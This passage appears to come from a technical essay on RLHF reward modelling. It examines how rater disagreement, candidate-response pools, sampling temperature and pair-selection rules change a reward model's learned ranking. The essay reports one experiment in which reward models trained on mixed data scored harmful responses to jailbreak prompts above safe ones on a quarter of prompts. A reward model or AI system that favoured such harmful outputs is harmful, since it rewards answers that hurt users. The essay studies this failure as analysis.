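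An exact method is possible if one rater of each type judges every pair and training keeps only the unanimous pairs. With three types, the odds that all three raters pick y₂, versus all three picking y₁, are the product of the three types' odds, which is exp(3Δ). The unanimous labels therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model whose gaps are three times the average gap. Since that model is well specified, the pool affects only how precise the result is.

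The unanimity filter in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does not have this property, though it looks similar, because its three annotators need not represent different types. If they are drawn at random from the whole population, requiring unanimity only cubes the population's overall odds, which do not determine the average reward.

The exact method wastes a lot of data. If each of ten types is equally likely to prefer either response in a pair, all ten agree about once in 512 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that converges on the right policy must discard every disagreement.

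Their larger experiment avoided wasting real annotators' labels by simulating three annotator types with different length preferences and resampling their choices until they agreed. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. Outside a simulation, real annotators would have to supply all the labels that this method discards. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average them, which uses all the data but requires identifying the types and training several models.

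### Costs of the alternatives

Nash learning also needs more comparison data. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes roughly 400 comparisons of a pair, and 50 responses make 1,225 pairs. A neural preference model can share information between similar pairs, but if it is too small to fit every pair, the common pairs again have more influence. Training also takes more computation. Scoring eight sampled responses with a reward model takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair of them with a preference model takes 28.

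Training a policy to play this game can also be hard. A policy that repeatedly learns to beat its latest version may cycle through romance, food and art without settling, as happened with repeated on-policy collection. Averaging over past policies or adding a KL penalty can stabilize training, but the penalty makes the result depend on the starting model again.

A maximal lottery randomises only when no response beats all the others, so it sometimes deliberately gives different answers to the same question. Some people may object to this, although language models already vary their answers when they sample. The variation is easier to accept in descriptions of Paris than in medical advice, where a cycle in raters' preferences would be a poor reason to tell patients different things.

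The opposite objection applies when there is a Condorcet winner. In the example of the grieving user, 55% of raters put the secular reply first, so the maximal lottery would never give anyone the religious or mixed reply. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* contrasts this with picking a random voter and using their favourite, which would produce the secular reply 55% of the time, the mixed reply 25% and the religious reply 20%.

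Replacing the aggregation rule does not make up for a missing response either. If raters never saw a religious reply, a preference model has to extrapolate how they would judge it, just as a reward model does.

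## Whether raters disagree enough for the pool to matter

The pool can change the order of the learned scores only if no single Bradley–Terry model generates the labels, so the competing views disagree about populations of raters with differing preferences. Most of the populations that produced such reversals in the earlier examples were invented, so settling the dispute depends on how real raters disagree.

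### Two kinds of rater, one set of scores

Suppose half the raters value A two points above B and B two points above C, the other half cannot tell the three apart, and all of them choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. The first half picks A over B 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so A beats B in 69% of comparisons overall. B beats C at the same rate.

A Bradley–Terry model that matches those two figures puts A 0.80 above B and B 0.80 above C, so it predicts that A beats C 83% of the time. The true figure is 74%. Because half the raters are guessing, A could never win more than 75% of the time, however good it was, but the model's logistic curve keeps rising towards 100%. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not itself a Bradley–Terry model.

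This misfit changes the gaps between scores, but no pool could change the order, because A does at least as well as B against every opponent. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, the share preferring A to C is at least as large as either of the other two shares. When every set of three responses meets this condition, no pool of independently drawn pairs can reverse the order of two responses.

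Raters can disagree severely without the choice of pool changing the ranking. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. Every contest splits 60–40 in favour of the earlier letter, so a stays ahead of b in any pool. The paper also constructs a population of ten small groups with the same 60–40 splits, although everyone in it ranks f fourth. Pairwise votes cannot distinguish the two populations. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. Predicting the effect of the pool does not require identifying these types, because the fitted scores depend only on the win probabilities and on which pairs raters see.

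Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward model ranks responses by their average utility if raters' opinions of each response vary independently around that average, with the same spread for every response. This condition fails when, for example, raters compare a joke that some love and others hate with a plain answer that everyone finds acceptable. The pool therefore matters when some responses divide raters more than others, or split them into different groups. The overall amount of disagreement is a poor guide to whether this happens.

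### How often raters disagree, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured disagreement between annotators in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators for each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. When pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference are excluded, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

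Those rates alone do not show that people have different preferences. If four annotators all preferred the same response but each clicked the wrong one 10% of the time, at least one would still disagree with the others on 34% of pairs. Disagreement is harder to explain as a mistake when at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative. Such pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

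Three of the researchers also read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded possible causes of the disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. The table shows the most common causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
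| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a difference in length may not explain why annotators disagreed, and nobody asked them to judge the pairs again to check for mistakes.

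Two people with identical tastes should agree with each other only about as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants preferred the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% if they had first called it "much better" and 59% if they had called it "slightly better". *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, which is not far below that overall rate. Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF, although the two studies used different tasks and the repeat test was very small.

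Wu's own experiment raises further doubts about how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses. On four trials each, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. But the page no longer showed the two responses side by side, so people may have missed swaps more because they didn't remember an unfamiliar text well than because they had no preference. Their original choices matched HH-RLHF's labels 56% of the time.

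A split vote might also mean that two responses are about equally good. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use agreement between annotators as a rough signal of how strong a preference is, but warn that the signal is noisy and confounded.

Uniform noise would not make the pool matter. If raters click the wrong response at rate f on every pair, a Borda score b becomes f + (1 − 2f)·b, which preserves the order as long as f is below one half. But real inconsistency does not seem to be uniform. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that it pushed ratings in particular directions in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Careless raters can therefore affect a ranking much as a group with its own tastes would.

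Developers cannot reliably find the divided pairs by looking for responses with nearly equal rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1, and their ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that predicted a distribution of opinions for each response did better, and the best scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

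### Whether one score per response fits real votes

Testing whether a single set of scores can explain raters' choices requires loops of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. A dataset with two responses per prompt has no such loops. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) notes the same difficulty in games, where most pairs of players never meet. The best evidence therefore comes from Chatbot Arena, where the same language models are compared repeatedly.

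When Xing applied the loop test to 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Sampling noise alone would have produced 2.5% on average and would have reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time. But the loops made little practical difference, since the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 of at most one bit of information per vote, and perhaps only 0.0013 bits after correcting for noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence for loops (p = 0.06).

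*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that voters in 1.8 million Arena votes separated related models more sharply than the models' scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted. One explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so a small advantage in those details decides the vote. Another is that voters disagree about features the two models share, which affects votes against other models but not votes between the two. Arena data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

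If the same multiplier applied to responses, it could change their ranking, but only where scores are close. Suppose B and C come from two versions of one model and A comes from another model. A's score is 0.55, B's is 0.50 and C's is 0. A beats B 51.2% of the time, but B beats C more often than A does (66.5% compared with 63.4%). B would therefore take first place once C made up more than about 29% of the pool. If A's score were 0.70, no pool could put B first. In the Arena data, correcting for relatedness barely changed the leaderboard.

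It is still unclear whether the multiplier applies to responses at all. Bakshi and colleagues also analysed 177,467 human comparisons of summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same model. But in the part of the data used to train reward models, the multiplier was 1.02 and its confidence interval included 1. They do not regard the combined result as confirmation.

Individual voters' rankings appear to differ much more, but the scoring method seems to account for much of that disagreement. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and found an average correlation with the overall ranking of only 0.04 when both used Bradley–Terry scores. The average was 0.43 when both used Elo ratings, which update after each vote. For 57% of users, the Bradley–Terry ranking was statistically indistinguishable from a random order, but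 too few votes per person would also produce that result.

Replacing people with AI raters does not guarantee consistent choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found larger violations of strong stochastic transitivity in language models' choices than noise around a single ordering would produce. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

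### Different instructions can act like different people

Raters who share values can still produce mixed data if they follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are about equally common. They trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on both, with no label showing which instruction the rater had followed.

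They then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human choices on the helpfulness test set.

| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
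| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. A harmful answer that does what the user asked can look very helpful, and the combined model could not detect when helpfulness was the wrong standard.

Siththaranjan and colleagues detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data without labels identifying it. They trained models that give each response a distribution of scores, and measured how much of the total variation came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each distribution. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the combined data. Another version, which scored each response by the low end of its distribution, ranked the harmful response higher on only 13.4%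 of jailbreak prompts and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness.

The experiment shows what happens when a reward model learns from two standards at once, but it did not vary the pool. A small example shows how the pool could matter in that case. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the pool contains a full answer, a refusal that suggests a safe alternative, and a bare refusal. Raters judging helpfulness rank them in that order. Raters judging harmlessness put the refusal with an alternative first, the bare refusal second and the full answer last. If 55% of comparisons use the helpfulness instruction, the full answer gets the highest reward when bare refusals make up less than 10% of the pool, and the refusal with an alternative gets the highest reward when they make up more. A developer who removed the bare refusals as useless could therefore end up giving the full answer the highest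 reward, even though raters given the same instruction never disagree.

Annotators may also apply different standards by accident if they interpret the same instructions differently. Outsiders can rarely check for this because labs normally keep their labelling instructions private, as Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training with human feedback.

### When the other responses are on the same screen

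In the cases so far, adding a response changed the fitted scores but not how raters judged the other responses. When raters see several responses at once, an extra one may also change those judgments. Reweighting the pairs or switching to a maximal lottery would not fix this, because the probability that one response beats another would depend on which other responses were shown.

The classic example is the decoy effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test, which Joel Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. People choose between two comparable products, then choose again after a third is added that is worse in every respect than one of them but not the other. The decoy effect occurs if adding the third product makes people more likely to choose the one that is clearly better than it. Adding a near-copy of a product can have the opposite effect, because some people who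 would have chosen the original choose the copy instead.

There is little evidence of either effect in people rating AI answers. The closest is a reanalysis of PRISM by Bakshi and colleagues. PRISM is useful here because it chose at random which models' answers appeared together. Across 7,990 screens of two to four answers, they tested whether a near-copy of a model took votes from it. The effect was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where the log odds shifted by 0.40 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.69). For models of different sizes, or different generations from one lab, the shift was close to zero. The reanalysis tested for vote-splitting, and there seem to be no controlled tests of Huber's design with people judging chatbot answers.

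AI raters are easier to test. In another experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, four language models judged answers to 200 prompts in groups of two or three. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of answer A raised the odds of answer B beating A by about 10%, enough to turn an even split into 52.5 to 47.5. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to about 3%, and its interval included zero. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found decoy effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, but the effects depended on exactly how the decoy compared with the other candidates.

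Developers can avoid these effects by showing raters two responses at a time, although earlier screens could still influence later ones. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the "both are bad" option, which accounts for 17% of votes, to examine whether Arena voters' standards have risen. A higher standard applied equally to both answers would not change which one a voter preferred.

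### Which tasks divide raters

The pool should matter least where someone can check the answer. Lambert explains that developers can build some pairs automatically, by preferring a correct mathematical solution to an incorrect one or by using code to check whether a response followed a formatting instruction. If every correct answer beats every wrong one, a wrong answer can't get a higher Borda score than a correct one, whatever the pool. The order of two correct solutions may still depend on the pool if raters differ over how much explanation they want. Human raters also miss errors, which can bring back the uneven attention that Xing described.

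Raters disagree more often about style, and length was the most common cause that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose 52% of raters prefer short answers, then medium, then long; 28% prefer long, then medium, then short; and 20% prefer medium, then long, then short. Short answers beat both medium and long ones 52–48, but medium answers beat long ones 72–28. The reward model will rank medium answers first once long ones make up more than about 9% of the pool.

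The case that raters' differences last is strongest for questions of value, such as whether to refuse a request or mention religion. The five-country survey found that people chose different values when the replies offered a clear contrast, and ways of refusing were a common source of disagreement in MultiPref. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these are also the questions people most often answer without a settled opinion. A developer could test this by having the same raters judge every pair among several responses to a prompt, then repeat the judgements some days later. The first round would show whether the pool could change the order of the responses, and comparing the two rounds would show how much of the disagreement lasted.

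## Whether decoding settings and response sources change rewards in practice

A developer can change the pool without changing the raters or prompts by turning down the temperature. The raters who prefer B to A by 55% to 45% still make choices that give A the higher learned reward when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. If the model answers with B 45% of the time, A 30% and C 25%, then C exceeds that threshold and A gets the higher reward.

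### Halving the temperature

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares the three probabilities, giving 0.2025, 0.09 and 0.0625. After rescaling, C's share is just under 18%. The table gives the shares and the fitted rewards, with C's reward set to 0.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
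| B's share | 45% | 57% |
| A's share | 30% | 25% |
| C's share | 25% | 18% |
| A's reward | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| B's reward | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The order of A and B switches at a temperature of about 0.6. Suppose β is 10 and policy training starts from the unaltered model in both cases. The reward learned at temperature 1 leads to a policy that writes A slightly more often than B, while the reward learned at 0.5 leads to one that writes B almost twice as often as A.

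The gaps are small, though. At temperature 1, A leads by 1.25 percentage points in Borda score, and that lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 17,000 comparisons of answers to this one prompt. Real datasets have far fewer comparisons per prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that raters typically compare a given response with another only once. A shift of this size therefore matters only if the same kind of response becomes rarer on many prompts, so that the network can learn from all of them.

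The calculation also treats each answer as a single draw, but real decoding applies the temperature to every token. The effect on whole answers therefore depends on where they diverge, for example on whether two of the three answers share a first token and differ at the second.

| Answers that share an opening | C's share at temperature 0.5 | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | B |
| A and B | 10.0% | B |
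| B and C | 19.9% | B, by a hair |
| A and C | 24.5% | A |

When responses A and C share an opening, the model first chooses between that opening (55%) and B's (45%). Halving the temperature changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%. The model then chooses between A and C, and the probability of choosing C at this step falls from 45% to 41%. C's overall probability is now 41% of 60%, or about 25%, which is almost the same as before. A developer can't work out the new mix of responses from the temperature setting alone, and has to sample responses and count them.

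Some candidate pools mix temperatures. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) samples at both 0.2 and 0.8, although it uses the pool to pick an answer with an already trained reward model, not to collect comparisons. If the three answers are again single draws, C's share is 23% at temperature 0.8, 4% at 0.2 and 14% in an even mixture. A would rank first with samples at 0.8 alone, and B would rank first with the mixture. Nucleus sampling can change the pool more abruptly. With p at 0.7, it would remove C altogether, because B and A already account for 75% of the probability.

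### Where developers get their responses

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta varied both the model version and the temperature. If one version writes C more often than the other, A, B and C are no longer compared with exactly the same responses, so the Borda result holds only approximately.

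According to Wang and colleagues, UltraFeedback used models of different sizes and families, prompted them with different principles, and had GPT-4 annotate the responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* adds that each pair was formed by taking four responses at random, making the highest-scoring one the chosen response, and picking the rejected one at random from the other three, which is a best-vs-random pair with N = 4.

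Recent projects differ widely in where they get candidate responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* draws on 30 open-weight models from 12 families, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, all at temperature 1 and with no nucleus cut-off. Each model also receives a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest. By contrast, according to the same paper, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, paired a small model with a large one from the same family and treated the large model's answer as the preferred one without comparing the two answers.

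*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, many of them from HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. Its developers added pairs generated with a stronger and a weaker version of DeepSeek-V3, and had the stronger version write bad responses too, for instance by giving it a slightly off-topic prompt. They argue that the responses in each pair would otherwise be too easy to tell apart. Another reason to do this is that if the stronger model always wrote the better response, the reward model could simply learn to recognise that model's style.

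Adding a weaker model to a pool can have the same effect as raising the temperature. Suppose a developer samples at temperature 0.5, where C's share is just under 18% and B ranks first, then adds a model that answers with C 40% of the time. Once the new model supplies more than about 11% of the responses, C's share exceeds 20% and A ranks first.

### Discarding close pairs and lopsided ones

Developers often filter the pairs before people see them. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a process used at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Several models answer each prompt, and GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 5. The developers drop pairs with equal scores, because there is nothing to learn from them, and pairs with extreme differences, such as 5 and 1, because a reward model can already tell those apart. This step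 removes nearly 60% of the pairs. Human annotators review the rest, and the developers discard almost half of those.

This saves labels and does no harm on the single-reward view, but with the A, B and C raters it can decide which response comes first. The earlier fits to two of the three pairs put B first when the lopsided A–C comparisons were left out, and A first when the close A–B ones were. Neither result depends on how common C is, because the model can match two win rates exactly however often each pair appears.

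Hu and colleagues compared reward models trained on the data before and after the human review, measuring accuracy on four public sets of human preferences. The review raised average accuracy from 67.5% to 68.3% for a 13-billion-parameter model and from 70.4% to 71.4% for a 65-billion-parameter one, with only a little over half as much data. That is good evidence for careful labelling, but they did not test the filter on its own, so the results don't show whether it changed the order of any responses.

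Other selection rules have similar side effects. *DCRM* (2025) scores every possible pair from an existing set of responses and keeps the highest-scoring pair. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains a model that also handles images, limits how often one response may appear. This stops a single response from dominating the comparisons, but a paraphrase of it would count as a new response.

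### Good pairs for the policy, bad pairs for the reward model

To show that the pool of candidate responses changes the reward model's target, an experiment needs labels that no single set of scores can fit. It must then test whether reward models trained on different pools rank the same responses differently, and whether the difference persists as the data grow. Higher accuracy is not enough, since a better-trained model of the same target would also be more accurate. A better final policy is even weaker evidence, as the results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* show.

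The researchers kept the prompts and the 30 models fixed and changed only the rule for choosing two responses. They used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the average judge score of the chosen and rejected responses on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns show the gain over the starting model in percentage points, on four benchmarks for the policy and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

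| How the method chose the two responses | Chosen / rejected | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.5 / 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.9 / 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Probably best and probably worst | 4.8 / 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Two that are probably good | 4.9 / 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The least certain pair | 3.7 / 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 4.5 / 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

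The fixed Qwen pairs produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. The least certain pairs barely improved the policy, but the reward model trained on them was about as good as one trained on random pairs. Readers can therefore learn very little about the reward model from a study that reports only the final policy.

The Qwen reward model may have performed poorly partly because of a lack of diversity, as the researchers argue, but its labels were also assigned differently. In every other row a judge decided which response was better, but here the larger model's response was always labelled better, even when it was worse. Strictly, this reward model learned to predict which of two Qwen models wrote the text. That change in target came from the labelling rule, so the result doesn't settle whether a different pool would have the same effect.

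For the remaining rows, a single judge scored each response separately, and the response with the higher score won. Because that judge's scores determine every label, the differences between these rows can only reflect how well the reward model learned the judge's scoring. Those differences are also less certain than they look. When the researchers repeated the "probably best and probably worst" method with five random seeds, the reward model's average gain was 27.7 points, the same as for random pairs. On another set of prompts, random pairs gained slightly more, 36.0 points against 34.8.

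The paper also varies the source models, using the same "probably best and probably worst" method. Using responses from all 30 models improved the policy by 11.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the 15 smallest and 1.7 for the 15 largest. Ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, achieved 9.0. The researchers conclude that diversity matters more than the number of models. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because the method needs a bad response to reject and 15 large models seldom supply one. The comparison covers only policies, so it doesn't show how these pools would affect a reward model.

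*Finding the Sweet Spot* isolates the choice of pairs even more cleanly. The researchers used one set of sampled responses and picked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of points and trained a policy on each dataset. The responses and the model that scored them stayed the same, so any difference between the policies came from the pairing. But the study again measured only the final policies.

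### Experiments with temperature

*Limited Preference Data?* (2025) comes closest to testing whether temperature affects a reward model. Its researchers added newly generated responses to a small preference dataset and measured the result with a "gold" reward that stood in for the truth. The gold reward was 1.72 with responses sampled at temperature 0.6, 1.78 at 1.0 and 1.63 at 1.2. It reached 1.94 when they generated artificial examples in the network's internal representation rather than as text, so the temperature mattered less than the method. Because the experiment used a single gold reward as the standard, it can show which temperature works best for learning that reward, but not whether raters who disagree would lead to a different reward.

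Wang and colleagues tested temperature in their experiments with mixed responses, in which a stronger model generated the first few tokens and Gemma-2 generated the rest. They sampled five responses for each prompt and used an existing reward model to pick the best and worst for DPO.

| Temperature | Gap between best and worst | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
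| 0.7 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

The gap between the best and worst responses widened steadily with temperature, while the average response score hardly changed. Wang and colleagues explain the peak at 0.7 as a trade-off between paired responses that are too similar to learn from at low temperatures and ones that are less typical of the model at high temperatures. The explanation is reasonable, but the whole pattern could be noise because the benchmark has only 805 prompts. If each counted as a simple win or loss, a win rate near 71% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show how temperature would affect what a reward model learns.

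High temperatures can also cause problems after a reward model has been trained. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had existing reward models pick the best of several solutions to competition mathematics problems. The picks became less accurate as the temperature rose, whereas the accuracy of taking the most common answer stayed about the same until the temperature passed 0.9. The highest-scoring wrong answers usually appeared fewer than five times among the samples for a problem. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward models had seen few responses like these in training, but they did not test this by retraining the models on other pools of responses. If they are right, a developer who collects comparisons at a low temperature should be wary of using the reward model at a high one.

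### Pairs that are too alike

Sun and colleagues varied the response pairs used to train reward models. They sampled ten responses per prompt from each of six language models, and a gold reward model served as the annotator, with some random errors. Each pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses in the "similar" condition and the best and worst responses in the "diverse" condition. A third condition used random pairs. To evaluate each trained reward model, the researchers used it to select the best of 500 responses and looked up the gold score of the selected response.

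Similar pairs often produced reward models that were of little use for choosing responses. The average gap in gold score between two random responses was about the same as between two middle-ranked ones. Most developers draw two responses at random, so their raters may often be choosing between answers of nearly equal quality.

The theory in the same paper, however, favors pairs that are close in reward, because the error bound grows when one response almost always wins. In the experiment, close pairs did worse because random errors determined many of their labels.

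Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts, which improved the reward models most when responses to the same prompt were alike. A gold reward model can do this easily because it scores each response separately, but a person would have to say whether a recipe is better than an explanation of tides. A would also be compared with responses from the whole dataset, so C's share of the answers to one prompt would hardly matter. The ranking of A and B would then depend on how raters compare each of them with answers to unrelated questions.

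They also trained classifiers to predict whether a response won its comparison, without considering the other response. When pairs are independent, this win rate is the Borda score. The classifiers did better than Bradley–Terry models when about 10% or more of the labels were wrong. But unlike Bradley–Terry models, the classifiers cannot adjust for how good the other response was, so the choice of pairs could affect their rankings even if one true score generated every label.

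Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, reached a different conclusion about close pairs in a simulation with 100 items. With about 550 comparisons, tournaments that repeatedly matched items with similar running scores recovered the true values better than random pairing did. The conclusions may differ because the tournaments had many rounds and compared each item with several others, whereas a response in a preference dataset is usually compared with only one. As in the work of Sun and colleagues, every item had one true value, so a better pairing rule could only bring the estimates closer to that value.

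### How many sampled responses are duplicates

The near-duplicate problem depends on how often sampled responses differ, which researchers have rarely measured. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) measures this on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, and counts two answers as distinct if they receive different scores on at least one of several criteria. Three independent samples from the original model at temperature 0.7 included at least two distinct answers 45.4% of the time. After training with GRPO, this fell to 10.8%, and the average number of distinct answers in a whole pool of candidates fell from 4.04 to 1.33.

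These figures limit how often a random pair would differ in a way the criteria could detect. If three samples are not all alike, two or three of the three possible pairs differ, so the chance is between 30% and 45% for the original model and between 7% and 11% after GRPO.

Raising the temperature did not solve this. It raised the score of the best answer in the pool by about 0.02 for both GRPO and the paper's own method, which trains for variety, so GRPO remained about 0.08 behind. The paper's method kept 3.33 distinct answers per pool. A developer who samples new responses from a heavily trained model for comparison may therefore find that a higher temperature restores little of the lost variety.

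The count is only a rough guide to duplication in a chatbot's answers. Two different wrong answers can both score zero on everything, and would count as the same. MuSiQue questions also have definite answers, so responses to them have less room to vary than responses to a request for advice or a poem.

The evidence from existing preference datasets is indirect. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rescored several of them with an independent reward model and found that many pairs in HelpSteer, the forerunner of HelpSteer2, had nearly equal scores. The paper suggests that some preferences in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback compare nearly identical responses. Nearly equal scores don't establish that the responses are similar, because a short, clear answer and a long, thorough one can be equally good.

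Human annotations in HelpSteer3 are a better clue, since a score of 0 means that the two responses are similar. *Nemotron-Cascade* removed these pairs, reducing the dataset from about 40,000 pairs to 36,000, so annotators had judged roughly one pair in ten to be similar. The score doesn't separate similar quality from similar content, but it does reflect human judgement of ordinary responses.

AI judges may hide near-duplicate pairs. When the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* gave whole-number scores, 14.7% of pairs tied. *ActiveUltraFeedback* then averaged over the judge's probabilities for each score, which removed every tie and agreed better with existing preferences. But the judge now always prefers one of two paraphrases, however small the difference in score. This breaks the assumption that preferences between near-duplicates split evenly, which Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee for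 near-duplicates relies on.

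## Whether the voting result holds for neural reward models

The theorem that reward learning ranks responses by Borda score assumes that each response's score can be set independently and that raters compare every pair many times. Neither assumption holds for reward models used in practice, because the network computes all scores from the same parameters and raters typically compare a given response only once.

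Taken literally, the theorem is not useful for such data. If each response had its own score and appeared in one comparison, training would keep widening the gap between the winner's score and the loser's, and nothing would connect one pair to another. Anything a reward model learns beyond the individual pairs comes from its shared parameters.

### Matching features instead of win rates

The simplest model with shared parameters is linear. A fixed network turns each response y into a list of numbers φ(y), called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(y) = θ · φ(y). Write μ(y, z) for how often raters compare y with z. Setting the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to θ to zero gives

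Σ μ(y, z) · [P(y ≻ z) − σ(r(y) − r(z))] · [φ(y) − φ(z)] = 0,

with one equation for each feature. In words, the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses is the same in the raters' choices as in the choices the model predicts. If length is a feature and raters' chosen responses are 20 words longer on average than the rejected ones, the model's predicted choices are 20 words longer too. This can hold even if no response appears twice.

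The Borda result is the special case in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The equations then require each response's predicted wins to equal its actual wins, which is the first step of the Borda proof. When there are fewer features than responses, there are fewer equations, and the model can be wrong about any particular response. The pool then determines the feature weights. A pair has more influence on a feature's weight if raters see it often or if its two responses differ a lot in that feature.

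Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Their proof requires only that training has reached a point where the slope is zero, but their interpretation also assumes that everyone's utility is linear in the same features and that the model later faces the same choices as often as the raters did. Under those assumptions, the model's average effect on each person's welfare is the same as if a randomly drawn rater had made each choice.

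A neural reward model usually ends in a linear layer, so the condition also applies to it, with the inputs to that layer as the features. The match is only approximate if training stops early or penalises large weights. But the network learns its features from the same comparisons, so the pool affects both the features and their weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues claim exact guarantees only when the features are fixed.

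### Three responses on one scale

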